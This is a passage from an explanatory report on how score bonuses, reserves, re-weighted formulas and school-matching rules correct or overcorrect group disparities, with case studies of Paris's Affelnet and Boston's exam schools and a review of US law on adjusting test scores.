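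Under the inferred preferences, the gain was worth 2.1 points of average score, or 37.5% of what the city lost by not having equal numbers from each tier. Under two other assumptions about how the city values representation, the gain was 8.7% or 9.7% of that loss. The method would also have admitted fewer pupils from the poorest tier and more from the second-richest, whose pupils had relatively high scores. The gain therefore applies to a city that values the four tiers equally, and a city most concerned about the poorest pupils might prefer its existing reserves.

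### Re-weighting the score

A selector can also change the weights in the scoring formula. Suppose a college weights grades and an admission test equally, and women win 150 of 500 places when the college wants at least 200. If women do better on grades than on the test, raising the weight on grades to 55% might be enough. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* uses this example to explain the appeal of the method. Every applicant is scored with the same formula, and the college doesn't need to know an applicant's sex to calculate a score. But the designer needs group data to choose weights that will change who is selected.

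Re-weighting can narrow the gap between groups only if the disadvantage differs between components. If group B trails by an average of 2 points on grades and 10 on the test, equal weights give an average gap of 6 points, and putting 80% of the weight on grades reduces it to 3.6. No set of weights can bring the average gap below 2 points.

Unlike a bonus, re-weighting also reorders people within each group. An applicant with an excellent test score and modest grades drops in the ranking, whatever their group. If the original weights were the best predictors of later performance, this lowers the quality of the selection. Mathioudakis and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best bonus is always combined with those original weights.

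They also compared the methods on the Chilean engineering applicants. For income and type of school, re-weighting gave a worse trade-off between disparity and predicted grades than bonuses did. The two methods differed less for gender, because high-school grades differ less between men and women than between income groups.

Finding suitable weights can be difficult. A score with two components has only one weight to choose, and each pair of applicants changes order at most once as that weight moves from 0 to 1. A pool of 1,000 applicants therefore has at most 499,500 changes of order to check. With three components, there are two weights to choose, and there can be billions of possible orders.

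*Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* proves that when a score has three or more components, the worst-case time to find a fair scoring function grows at least roughly with the square of the number of applicants. Ten times as many applicants would take at least about 100 times as long. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about how hard it is to find three numbers that add up to zero. With no limit on the number of components, the problem is NP-hard.

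These are worst cases, and the paper offers two practical algorithms. The first, for when there are few places, tracks the boundary between the last winner and the first loser as the weights change and ignores other changes in order. The second, for when there are many places, turns the task into a mixed-integer program, which commercial and free software can solve. On real data, the algorithms were up to several orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method.

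Cai extends the approach to several groups and looks for the fair formula closest to the original. If the college also wanted at least 10% of its places to go to Black applicants, the algorithm might find that weights of 54% and 46% meet both targets, or that no weights between 45% and 55% do. This search is NP-hard even with two components, because ties are hard to settle when many groups have targets.

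Cai measures closeness either by the change in the weights or by the loss of utility, meaning the fall in the winners' total score under the original formula. In a small example with two places, moving the weights from 50–50 to 60–40 reduces that total from 1.45 to 1.425, a loss of 1.7%. Minimizing the loss of utility can also produce weights that are less sensitive to small changes. But the selector fits the weights to one pool, so a re-weighted formula, like a bonus, can miss its target the next year.

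### Many schools in one matching system

When many schools fill places through one system, a bonus at one school can affect who gets into another. Most such systems use deferred acceptance. Pupils apply to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, where they can displace someone provisionally kept. The process ends when there are no more rejections. The result is stable, meaning no pupil prefers to their own school one that has an empty place or has admitted someone it ranks lower.

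A stronger preference can hurt the group it is meant to help. Suppose three schools, North, South and East, each have one place and set their own tests. Adam is from group A, and Bea and Ben are from group B.

| Pupil | Order of preference | Score at North | Score at South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | North, South, East | 80 | 85 |
| Bea | South, North, East | 78 | 70 |
| Ben | North, East, South | 76 | 60 |

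Without a bonus, Adam gets North, Bea gets South and Ben gets East. If every school adds 5 points for group B, Ben's 81 beats Adam's 80 at North, so Adam applies to South, where his 85 beats Bea's 75. Bea then applies to North, where her 83 beats Ben's 81, and Ben goes to East. The bonus moves Bea from her first choice to her second and leaves Ben where he was, and nobody in group B gains. No other assignment is stable in either case.

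Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, proves the stronger result that in some markets affirmative action hurts every minority student under any stable system. The same can happen under top trading cycles, a well-known alternative in which students in effect exchange their priorities at different schools. Jiao and Tian (2018), in *Two further impossibility results on responsive affirmative action in school choice*, show that two methods designed to give students better matches than deferred acceptance can also leave the favored group worse off when it is given stronger preference.

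These results prove that the harm can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. *Effective affirmative action in school choice* (Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim, 2013) simulated a different policy, a cap on the number of majority students, and found that up to 25% of minority students and 55% of majority students could be worse off. The paper proposes reserves instead, which let majority students take any places that minority students leave empty.

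The example with Adam, Bea and Ben depends on schools ranking pupils differently. If every school used the same scores and gave the same bonus, deferred acceptance would amount to letting pupils choose in order of their totals. A larger bonus would then either change nothing or help at least one member of the group, because the highest-scoring member whose place changed would have fewer pupils choosing before them. Other members could still get worse places.

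In *School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments*, Kitahara and Okumura (2026) propose comparing the rankings with and without the bonus. Under their rule, a pupil has a binding claim to a place only if both rankings put that pupil ahead of the person who holds it. When the rankings disagree, the system can give the place to either pupil.

At North, only the ranking with the bonus puts Ben ahead of Adam, so Adam can keep the place. At South, both rankings put Adam ahead of Bea, but Adam doesn't want to move there. The original assignment is therefore acceptable, and Bea keeps her first choice. In this example, Kitahara and Okumura's method must produce this assignment.

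The method adapts Onur Kesten's 2010 algorithm, which finds applications that set off a chain of rejections without helping the applicant, like Ben's to North, and removes them where the rules allow. Kitahara and Okumura allow this only where the two rankings disagree. They prove that no other assignment that respects the binding claims is better for some members of the favored group and worse for none, and that a weaker bonus can't produce such an assignment either. Individual members can still lose when the bonus increases. Pupils can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under Kesten's algorithm, which is impossible under deferred acceptance.

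Çelebi and Flynn prove that if every school uses its own best adaptive priority schedule, deferred acceptance produces the only stable assignment in a large market, and pupils do best to list their true preferences. By contrast, most large Chinese cities fill reserved and open places in two separate rounds. Pupils can check their results easily, but they may have to choose between a safe place in the first round and a chance of a better one in the second.

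### Which device suits which circumstances

| Circumstances | Suitable device | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Score gaps are stable, and applicants need to know their totals in advance | Fixed bonus | The group's share of places changes if the gap changes |
| The group's share of places matters most | Reserve, with reserved places filled first | The difference in cut-offs can become large |
| The share matters, but the selector won't accept a very large difference in scores | Reserve with a limit on that difference | The group can miss its target in a weak year |
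| Gaps vary, and the selector can say how much another place for the group is worth | Adaptive priority | Applicants can't calculate their bonus in advance |
| Many candidates have tied scores | Reserve with a lottery within each group | Chance decides many of the places |
| The selector can't use each person's group, and the group does much better on some components | Re-weighted score | It may not reach parity, and it reorders people within groups |
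| Schools with different rankings share a matching system | Bonus with Kitahara and Okumura's method, or adaptive priorities | Officials must change the matching rules or every school's admission rule |

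## Testing for overcorrection before and after use

A fixed bonus is right for one pool and one cut-off, so a selector who keeps it needs to know how much it could overcorrect or undercorrect when either changes. Paris and Boston both gave extra points to disadvantaged pupils applying to sought-after public schools, learned from the results that a fixed bonus can correct by the wrong amount, and later replaced or dropped the points.

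### How a bonus creates a reverse disparity

The table shows errors in bonuses calculated earlier. The first five rows use the normal-score example, where a bonus of 8.6 points gives both groups a selection rate of 10% when θ is 10%. The last two use the 1,000-pupil example, where the selector adds together separate bonuses for low income and public schooling. The gap is the favored group's selection rate minus the other group's, so a positive gap is a reverse disparity.

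| Error | What happens | Favored group's rate | Other group's rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus too large for the spread of scores | An easy exam halves every difference between scores | 23.0% | 4.4% | +18.6 |
| Cut-off not as planned | θ is 30% | 34.3% | 28.1% | +6.2 |
| Cut-off not as planned | θ is 2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | −0.8 |
| Changed pool | The gap in average scores shrinks from 6 to 3 | 14.6% | 8.0% | +6.6 |
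| Changed pool | The gap in average scores grows from 6 to 9 | 6.2% | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Double counting | Rates by income | 12.9% | 7.1% | +5.8 |
| Double counting | Rates by type of school | 14.8% | 5.2% | +9.6 |

The easy exam causes the largest overcorrection. It halves every difference between scores, so the bonus needed for parity also halves, to 4.3 points. The old bonus then creates a gap in the opposite direction that is larger than the 11.9-point gap the selector set out to close.

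Whether a cut-off error makes the bonus too large or too small depends on which group's scores vary more. In this example, group B's scores vary less than A's, so the bonus is too large when θ is higher than planned and too small when it is lower. If B's scores varied more, the reverse would be true.

A change in the pool can also make the bonus too large or too small, but only if the scores or θ change. If B grew from 30% to 50% of the candidates and nothing else changed, 8.6 points would still give parity, because the quantile rule does not depend on group size. But a larger pool competing for the same number of places lowers θ, which changes the bonus needed.

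Double counting of related traits pushes only toward a reverse disparity.

A bonus can also hurt a third group that the designer left out of the calculation. The 8.6-point bonus raises the cut-off from 81.0 to 82.8. If the pool also contains a few members of a group C, whose scores have a mean of 67 and an SD of 10, their selection rate falls from 8.1% to 5.7%. This is further below the overall rate of 10%, even though A and B reach parity.

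### The low-income bonus in Paris

Paris assigns pupils to public high schools through Affelnet, a matching system that ranks the applicants to each school by points. *La réforme d’Affelnet-lycée à Paris* (Charousset and Grenet, 2023) describes the scale in use until 2020. Pupils got 9,600 points for choosing a school in their own quarter of the city, up to 9,600 for their school results, and 4,800 if they received a means-tested grant.

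In Paris, strong pupils without the bonus rarely beat weak pupils who received it, even though it was worth only half the maximum for school results. Fack and Grenet (2016), in *Mixité sociale et scolaire dans les lycées parisiens*, explain how the city calculated the points for school results on an earlier scale with the same proportions, where the bonus was 300 points and the maximum for school results was 600. The city converted the grades in each subject so that the average was 100 and each SD was worth 10, added up the subjects, and rescaled the totals so that the best pupil in Paris had 600.

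If the best pupil in the city was 2 SDs above average in every subject, an average pupil would have 500 points, and one 2 SDs below average in every subject would have 400. A 300-point bonus would put that last pupil 100 points ahead of the best. Fack and Grenet accordingly describe the bonus as giving low-income pupils priority over most other pupils in their district.

Across the city, the results looked good. In the 14 most socially advantaged lycées, the low-income share rose from 5% in 2007, the year before Affelnet began, to 20% in 2020, close to the share among entrants to all the city's public lycées. Part of the rise came after 2017, when the city had switched to reserves, but Fack and Grenet isolated the effect of the bonus by running the 2012 assignment with and without it. The bonus cut social segregation between lycées by nearly 20%, which almost canceled the effect of ranking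 pupils by grades. It also narrowed the difference in quality between the schools that low-income pupils and other pupils entered. Average baccalauréat (school-leaving exam) results were 0.60 points lower at low-income pupils' first-choice schools than at other pupils' first choices, but only 0.16 points lower at the schools that admitted them.

The same bonus overshot badly at lycée Turgot, in the center of the city, a case that helped prompt Gale and Marian's algorithm. Low-income pupils made up 83% of the school's 2016 entering class, according to Le Monde's *A Paris, un «bonus ZEP» pour entrer au lycée* (2018). The likely causes were the size of the bonus and the pattern of choices. Low-income pupils usually got their first choice, and they tended to choose somewhat less selective schools than other pupils did. A school that many of them listed would therefore admit them first and run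 out of places before it reached most of the others. A points scale doesn't prevent this, because a bonus doesn't limit how many people it can bring in.

From 2017 the city instead had each lycée reserve places for low-income pupils according to their share of final-year pupils in the city's public middle schools. The points stayed on the scale, but they no longer determined how many low-income pupils a school took. The education authority told Le Monde that the change had corrected the problem at Turgot.

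The authority tested its next bonus before using it. In 2018 it planned 480 points for pupils who had spent all four years at one of 30 middle schools in disadvantaged areas and who didn't receive the grant. Officials ran the algorithm on the choices families made in 2017. About 900 pupils would have had a slightly better result, and 200 of those would have got their first choice. This was a useful check on the size of the bonus, but it couldn't show how families would change their choices in response. Fack and Grenet warn that their own simulation has the same limit.

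### The 2021 reform in Paris

In 2021 Paris introduced a bonus based on the pupil's middle school instead of the pupil's own income. The French education ministry gives each school a social position index based on parents' occupations. Pupils got 1,200 points if their school's index was below the national average, 600 if it was between the national and Paris averages, and nothing if it was above the Paris average. The reserves for low-income pupils became target shares, with higher targets at the most advantaged lycées.

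The city also redrew the priority areas. Pupils now got 32,640 points for any of five lycées within 25 minutes of their local middle school, and 17,760 or 16,800 for other lycées. That gap of at least 14,880 points is more than a pupil could gain from school results and all social bonuses combined, so the new bonus matters mainly among pupils from the same area.

The 1,200 points are a quarter of the old low-income bonus but still large compared with the differences between good pupils. Half the points for school results come from teachers' ratings of eight broad competences. A pupil loses 120 points for each competence rated one level below the top (Charousset and Grenet, 2023, *Peut-on concilier ouverture sociale et excellence scolaire*). A pupil from a disadvantaged middle school could be one level below the top in all eight, losing 960 points, and still finish 240 points ahead of an otherwise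 identical pupil with top ratings from an advantaged school. Scores also bunch at the maximum. In 2022, 24% of the 977 Paris pupils who applied to the two most prestigious lycées, Henri-IV and Louis-le-Grand, had a perfect total.

Charousset and Grenet measured social segregation as the share of the variation in pupils' social position that lies between schools instead of within them. A value of zero would mean that pupils' average social position was the same in every public lycée. The index fell 39%, from 0.111 in 2019 to 0.068 in 2022. To separate the causes, they reran the 2021 and 2022 assignments without the school bonus, keeping families' choices unchanged. The bonus accounted for between a third and a half of the fall, and the new priority areas accounted for the rest.

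Pupils who got no bonus were worse off, particularly where the nearby lycées were popular. In 2021, pupils from about 20 middle schools, mostly in the center and northwest, had trouble getting into the schools they wanted. The city adjusted the areas for 2022, but at about ten middle schools, up to 15% of pupils still had too few points for any of their five priority lycées. Charousset and Grenet suggest giving every middle school at least one priority lycée that doesn't fill up.

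In a three-year review, also titled *La réforme d’Affelnet-lycée à Paris* (2024), the same researchers put the index at 0.056 in 2023, 49% below its 2019 level. Including private lycées, which recruit outside Affelnet, the fall was 27%. Between 2020 and 2023, the share of pupils who got their first choice rose from 62% to 77% among low-income pupils and from 49% to 60% among the others. The average social position of the pupils admitted moved closer to the city average at 22 lycées but further from it at 13.

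Fondapol, a French think tank, called the earlier 39% drop misleading. It subtracted the index from 1 to measure mixing, which had risen only 5%, from 0.889 to 0.932. Charousset and Grenet reply that the 5% measures progress from an unrealistic starting point, a city where every pupil at a school has the same social position, while their own percentage measures how far Paris has moved toward perfect mixing. Two other standard indices, based on parents' occupations, fell by 35% and 27% over the same three years, so the choice of index affects the size of the improvement but not whether there was one.

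The review recommends a continuous bonus that falls gradually as the school's index rises, which would remove the 600-point jumps between schools with almost the same intake. It also suggests a normalized scale, because the real weight of each component depends on how much it varies between pupils, and families can't tell that from the number of points. The 4,800-point bonus had this flaw.

Henri-IV and Louis-le-Grand, which joined Affelnet in 2022, reserve places for different groups of pupils and set the numbers to avoid overcorrection. Officials choose the number of places for low-income pupils so that their results stay close to other pupils' results. They divide the remaining places among pupils from advantaged, intermediate and disadvantaged middle schools, adjusting the numbers until the cut-offs are not too far apart and every Paris applicant with a perfect total has a place at one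 of the two schools. The low-income share at the two lycées rose from 11% in 2021 to 21% in 2022 and was 19% in 2023. New pupils' average rank on the national exam at the end of middle school stayed at about the 95th percentile.

### Boston's exam schools

Boston has three selective public schools, known as exam schools, which together invite about 1,000 pupils into seventh grade each year. Under a policy adopted in 2021, the city sorted neighborhoods into eight socioeconomic tiers and gave each tier nearly the same number of places. Within each tier, it ranked pupils by a 100-point score from grades and an entrance test, plus any bonus points. Pupils got 10 bonus points if at least 40% of their school's pupils were economically disadvantaged, and 15 if they were homeless, in state care or living in public housing.

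The school points therefore came on top of a reserve that already limited competition to pupils from similar neighborhoods. In the top tiers, where many applicants had nearly perfect scores, 10 points were decisive. *Updated Exam School Admissions Policy Modification Recommendation* (Skipper, 2024), a memo from the city's school superintendent, lists the lowest scores that earned a place in 2023–24. At Boston Latin School, the cut-off in tier 7 was 100.2, so a pupil with perfect grades and a perfect test score but no extra points could not get in, while a pupil from a high-poverty school needed only 90.2 before the bonus.

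Skipper proposed setting the points separately for each tier. The bonus in a tier would equal the gap in average scores between its applicants from high-poverty schools and its other applicants, up to 10 points. The district simulated this rule on the 2023–24 applicants, and the table shows four of the eight tiers, from least to most advantaged.

| Tier | Old school points | New school points | Boston Latin cut-off, actual | Boston Latin cut-off, simulated |
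|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| 7 | 10 | 4 | 100.2 | 97.9 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 99.1 | 97.6 |

The old bonus was two and a half times the average gap in tier 7 and five times the gap in tier 8. The new bonus removed most of this excess, although equal averages don't guarantee parity. Skipper also wanted to use a multi-year average in later years. Few applicants for ninth- and tenth-grade entry came from high-poverty schools, so their gaps varied widely between tiers, and the district used the seventh-grade figures instead.

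The simulation also shows that the points were poorly targeted. The bonus was meant to help disadvantaged pupils, but it gave its largest advantage to some who weren't disadvantaged. In 2023–24, 408 such applicants got the 10 points, and 351 of them (86%) won places. A much smaller group of 29 applicants were disadvantaged but went to schools that earned no points, and 16 of them (55%) won places. Under the new rule, 321 of the first group (79%) and 19 of the second (66%) would have won places.

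The change took effect for pupils entering in September 2024. All 11 applicants with a perfect 100 won their first-choice school, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *New data drive review of city exam school admissions*. By the 2025–26 round, Boston Public Schools also prevented double counting by giving pupils who qualified for both kinds of bonus only the 15 points.

The reserve still kept out many high scorers, because each tier had almost the same number of places regardless of how many pupils applied. In the first round under the new points, everyone who applied from tier 1 got a place, compared with 46% in tier 8. Reducing the bonus points couldn't fix this. For 2025–26 the city merged the eight tiers into four.

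In June 2025 officials presented a review of the whole policy. They had found that the school points did little to make the invitations more representative of the city and made it "mathematically difficult" for some high scorers to get a place, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Policy, history on exam schools put BPS at risk vs. US priorities*. Since 2022–23, applications from the two most advantaged tiers had fallen 26%, while those from the other six had risen 48%. Will Austin, an education consultant, argued that families in the top tiers had come to see admission as almost a raffle and were applying elsewhere.

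The Dorchester Reporter's *Exam school review sets stage for more admission ‘tweaks’* describes several alternatives that the review simulated. Tiers with equal numbers of applicants would have raised the white share by five percentage points and lowered the Black share by up to four. Officials warned that they couldn't draw such tiers until all applications were in, which might delay invitations.

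In September 2025 Skipper proposed ending the school points, cutting the housing points from 15 to 10 and giving 20% of places to the highest scorers in the city, regardless of tier. WBUR's *Boston proposes modifying exam school admissions with seats for top citywide students* quotes a parent who said some families had tried to move their children to a different school in fifth grade to get the points. Rosann Tung, a researcher who helped design the 2021 policy, objected that pupils at most of the city's public schools had no hope of a place before that policy, and that the citywide places would go to affluent families.

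The school committee approved the plan in November 2025 by four votes to two. The district's simulations projected that Black pupils' share of invitations would fall to 15% and that white pupils' share would rise to 33%, as WBUR's *Boston School Committee approves changes to exam school admissions* reports. WBUR compares these with 20% and 27% under the old policy. But those look like averages over four years, and in the latest round, for pupils entering in 2025–26, the shares were already 15% and 32%. Measured against that round, the new rules would change almost nothing for these two groups. The projection also bundles three changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ending the school points. (Parents who object to the tiers had sued the district, and a judge dismissed their suit in March 2026, according to Adame (2026), in *Parents group pledges to fight on after judge dismisses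 lawsuit*.)

Boston also ran simulations before it adopted the points. The Exam School Task Force (2021) tested a 10% bonus for pupils at high-poverty schools on the 2020–21 applicants. It set the threshold for a high-poverty school at 50% disadvantaged pupils and weighted grades and the test equally, but the city later lowered the threshold to 40%, and by 2025 grades counted for 70%. The simulation also left out pupils' preferences among the three schools and filled 125 places per tier without assigning them to schools, so it couldn't show that one school's cut-off in one tier would rise above 100.

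### A test routine

A designer can find most of these problems in past data before announcing a bonus.

1. Choose the measure of disparity and a tolerance on both sides of parity before looking at any results. A rule that only triggers when the favored group falls short will never detect overcorrection.
2. Set the bonus using some years' applicants and apply it to other years that played no part in setting it. The New York bonuses passed a test of this kind on one later year, but one year may not include an easy exam or a surge of applicants. With five years of records, the designer can leave out each year in turn and set the bonus on the other four.
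3. Simulate the real procedure, including preferences among schools, ties and any reserves, and calculate selection rates at each school and at every cut-off that might plausibly occur.
4. Report every group's rate, including groups that get no bonus and combinations of traits. Check also whether any candidate without a bonus could score the maximum and still lose.
5. Repeat the simulation with changed behavior, for example with a tenth of the eligible families choosing more selective schools, or with some families moving to a school that earns points.

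The table shows the third step for the 8.6-point bonus in the normal-score example.

| θ | B's selection rate | A's selection rate | Difference in points | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 4.4% | 5.3% | −0.9 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 22.0% | 19.1% | +2.9 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 34.3% | 28.1% | +6.2 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 58.3% | 46.5% | +11.8 | 1.25 |

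The bonus is worst at a θ of 50% when measured by the difference in rates, but at 2% when measured by the ratio. A selector who expects to take between 5% and 20% would see a ratio between 0.84 and 1.15 and could reasonably keep the bonus.

Selection rates vary by chance from year to year, so a very narrow tolerance will cause false alarms. Suppose 300 people from B and 700 from A compete for 100 places, and the bonus exactly equalizes their expected selection rates. The number selected from B will average 30, with a standard deviation (SD) of about 4.4, and the difference in selection rates will average zero, with an SD of about 2 percentage points. The four-fifths rule, applied in both directions to accept ratios from 0.8 to 1.25, would reject this bonus in about three years out of ten. A tolerance of 4 points either way would reject it in about one year in twenty. Pooling three years of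 results cuts the SD of the difference to 1.2 points and allows a tighter limit. In a pool of 10,000, one year of results is enough to set a limit below 1.5 points.

Capping the bonus limits overcorrection when the forecast of θ is wrong. Suppose θ could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. The parity bonus in the example falls from 9.3 points at 5% to 7.0 at 30%, so a designer can rule out a reverse disparity anywhere in that range by capping the bonus at 7 points. But if θ turns out to be 10%, the capped bonus would be too small for parity, with a selection rate of 7.9% for B and 10.9% for A.

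Unlike a cap in raw points, a bonus stated in SDs protects against overcorrection on an easy exam. The 8.6-point bonus is 0.86 SD when group A's SD is 10. If an easy exam halves that SD to 5, the same rule gives 4.3 points, which is the parity bonus. Applicants would know the formula in advance but not the exact number of points. If people can qualify for several bonuses, the cap should apply to the combined bonus.

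After the first real round, the selector should compare the results with the simulation, using the same measure and tolerance. One year outside the limit is a reason to check whether the exam was unusual or the mix of applicants changed. With the 4-point tolerance above, a perfect bonus would miss on the same side in both years of only about 1 in 800 pairs of consecutive years, so a second miss on the same side is a strong reason to change the bonus.

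Changing the bonus after every round can make the policy confusing. Boston had adjusted its exam-school policy every year since 2020, and its own review found the result difficult to understand. Skipper asked for the 2025 rules to stay fixed for at least three years, long enough to judge them. A fixed period works better if the selector also publishes the review date and how large a miss would trigger an earlier review. Tier 7's cut-off of 100.2 would have justified an early review under almost any such rule.

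## Checking whether United States law allows it

A bonus that produces parity in every simulation can still be illegal. In the United States, its legality depends mainly on which trait earns the points and whether the selector is an employer or a school. The table shows federal law as of the end of 2026.

| Points for | Employment tests | Selective schools and universities |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color or national origin | Illegal | Illegal at public institutions and at private ones that take federal money |
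| Sex | Illegal, though one appeals court allows separate fitness standards | Illegal or very hard to defend, except at private undergraduate colleges |
| Disability | No federal ban | No federal ban |
| Low income or school attended | No federal ban, unless the points stand in for race | Legal so far, but the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a related case |
| Military service | Legal where a statute grants them | No federal ban |

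Some states go further. California and Michigan, for example, ban preferences by race or sex in public jobs and public education.

### Points on employment tests

Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting employment test scores, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The section amends Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and covers hiring, promotions and job referrals. Congress passed it to stop the norming of the federal aptitude battery.

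The ban therefore covers more than bonuses and within-group norming. It also covers a racial reserve that an employer fills in order of test scores, because the reserve gives each group its own cut-off, even if nobody calculates it.

Section 106 has no exception for bonuses that make selection more accurate. Even if a test under-predicted one racial group's job performance, as in Cole's worked case, so that a one-SD bonus would select better workers, an employer who added the points would break the law. The employer would have to find a better test instead. Under the same section of the U.S. Code (1995), employers may act on the results of a professionally developed ability test, provided that they don't design, intend or use it to discriminate.

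The list of traits doesn't include disability or age. The Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't let people sue over discrimination for lacking a disability, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that the federal age-discrimination law lets employers favor older workers over younger ones. Federal law therefore doesn't ban a bonus for disabled applicants, even though disability is a protected trait.

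Employers sometimes group close scores into bands and treat everyone in a band as tied. White firefighters in Chicago argued that this was a form of race-norming. In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected the argument, reasoning that banding is an ordinary way to remove meaningless differences between scores. But Judge Richard Posner added that banding would be illegal if an employer adopted it to make Black candidates' lower scores seem higher.

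The same rules apply to scoring software. Section 106 doesn't define an employment-related test, so it's debatable whether the term covers a model that scores résumés. That matters little for a bonus based on race or sex, because Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment applies to every selection method. Buying the software from a vendor doesn't protect the employer, and the vendor may be liable too. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue Workday, which makes hiring software, as an agent of the employers that use it.

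An older approach considers group membership without changing scores. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let a California county promote Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, although he scored 75 in the interview and she scored 73. The county had no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs, and its affirmative action plan let managers count sex as one factor among qualified candidates. Adding 3 points to Joyce's score would have produced the same result, but section 106 now forbids adding points this way if the interview counts as a test.

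The 1991 Act did not affect lawful affirmative action plans. *Using Algorithms to Tame Discrimination* (Desai, Gupta and Salem, 2023) explains that such a plan must correct a specific problem, such as a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, and that the legal status of broader corporate diversity programs is uncertain. The Supreme Court has since grown more hostile to group preferences, so an employer who relied on *Johnson* today would take a considerable risk.

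### Separate fitness standards for men and women

Read literally, section 106 also bans separate fitness standards for each sex. The leading case is *Bauer v. Lynch*, decided in 2016 by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states. FBI trainees had to pass a fitness test that included 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women. Jay Bauer did 29 and failed. He sued under section 106 and Title VII's general ban, and won in the trial court because he would have passed if he had been a woman.

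The Fourth Circuit overturned that decision. It held that an employer may use different standards that reflect physiological differences between the sexes, as long as they impose an equal burden on men and women. On this view, 30 push-ups by a man and 14 by a woman show the same level of fitness, so the FBI was requiring the same fitness of both sexes.

The FBI had based each sex's standard on how trainees of that sex performed, which is close to within-group norming. But the court relied on physical differences between men and women, so its decision gives little support for a group bonus on a reasoning test. The case also concerned a pass mark, so a woman who passed with 14 push-ups didn't take a place from Bauer. In ranked selection, a lower cut-off for one group displaces someone from another. Other appeals courts aren't bound by the decision and could read section 106 more literally.

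### Throwing out the results

An employer who can't adjust the scores might consider discarding them. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of its firefighter promotion exams in 2004. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). All ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city refused to certify the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

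In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Minority candidates' pass rates were far below four-fifths of white candidates' rates, but the Court held that this gap alone did not make the city liable. The city would have been liable only if the exams weren't job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The Court found no strong evidence of either.

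Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, linked this rule to section 106. He reasoned that an employer that can't rescore a test by race also can't take the greater step of discarding the test to get a better racial balance. Under the opinion, employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven could have chosen another exam beforehand, but once candidates had studied for this one and seen their results, the city needed much stronger evidence to abandon it.

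The weights in a scoring formula can also lead to a suit. New Haven weighted the written exam 60% and the oral exam 40%. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter who had the top score on the oral exam, sued after *Ricci*, arguing that fire departments normally weighted them 30% and 70%, which would have made him eligible for promotion. In 2011 a federal appeals court let his suit proceed. An employer can therefore face a disparate-impact claim if it chooses weights without checking whether they are job-related, and a disparate-treatment claim if it changes them after seeing the results.

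### Points for race or sex in admissions

The best-known racial bonus in American admissions was the University of Michigan's. The university scored undergraduate applicants on a 150-point scale and generally admitted anyone with at least 100. It gave 20 points to every applicant from an under-represented racial or ethnic minority. An A average was worth 20 points more than a B average, and a perfect SAT score was worth 12 points.

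In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the points by six votes to three. The majority objected that the university gave them automatically, without considering what each person would contribute, and that they were decisive for almost every minimally qualified minority applicant. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld the Michigan law school's admissions plan. The school considered race when it read each file but assigned no fixed number of points for it.

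In these two decisions, the Court struck down the more transparent method. Applicants could work out exactly how much race counted from the undergraduate scale, but nobody could do that at the law school. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her *Gratz* dissent that an open program was better than reaching similar numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises".

Walsh (2003) reported in *Justices Give K-12 Go-Ahead to Promote Diversity* that legal experts took the two rulings as permission for many race-conscious practices in K-12 schools. That reading lasted until 2007, when the Court struck down the racial tie-breakers that Seattle and Louisville used to assign pupils to schools.

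*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended most of what *Grutter* had allowed. The Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had discriminated illegally by counting race as one factor among many in admissions. The decision binds public universities through the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, and private ones through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. Chief Justice John Roberts called admissions "zero-sum", meaning that an advantage for some applicants disadvantages others.

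The Court also faulted the universities for having goals that no judge could measure and no date for stopping. A bonus calculated to produce racial parity has a measurable goal, but its legal position is worse because that goal is racial balance, which the Court has repeatedly called unconstitutional. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a university may give credit for the courage or determination an essay shows, as long as it doesn't turn that credit into points for everyone of the same race.

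Different rules apply to bonuses based on sex. Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, covers admissions at graduate and professional schools and most public colleges, but not at private undergraduate colleges. In 2000 a federal judge ruled that the University of Georgia had violated Title IX by giving extra points to male applicants. A selective public high school would have to defend a sex bonus under the Equal Protection Clause, which requires an exceptionally strong justification.

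### Veterans' points and the test for neutral rules

A bonus for a trait that the law doesn't protect can have a large effect on a protected group and still be legal. The leading example is preference for veterans. Federal agencies that rank applicants by numerical score add 5 points to the passing scores of many veterans and 10 points to those of disabled veterans. Title VII explicitly preserves laws that grant such preferences.

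Massachusetts went much further than adding points by ranking every veteran who passed a civil service exam above all non-veterans. This is equivalent to a bonus larger than the gap between the pass mark and a perfect score. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In 1971 Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on an exam for a state job but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans.

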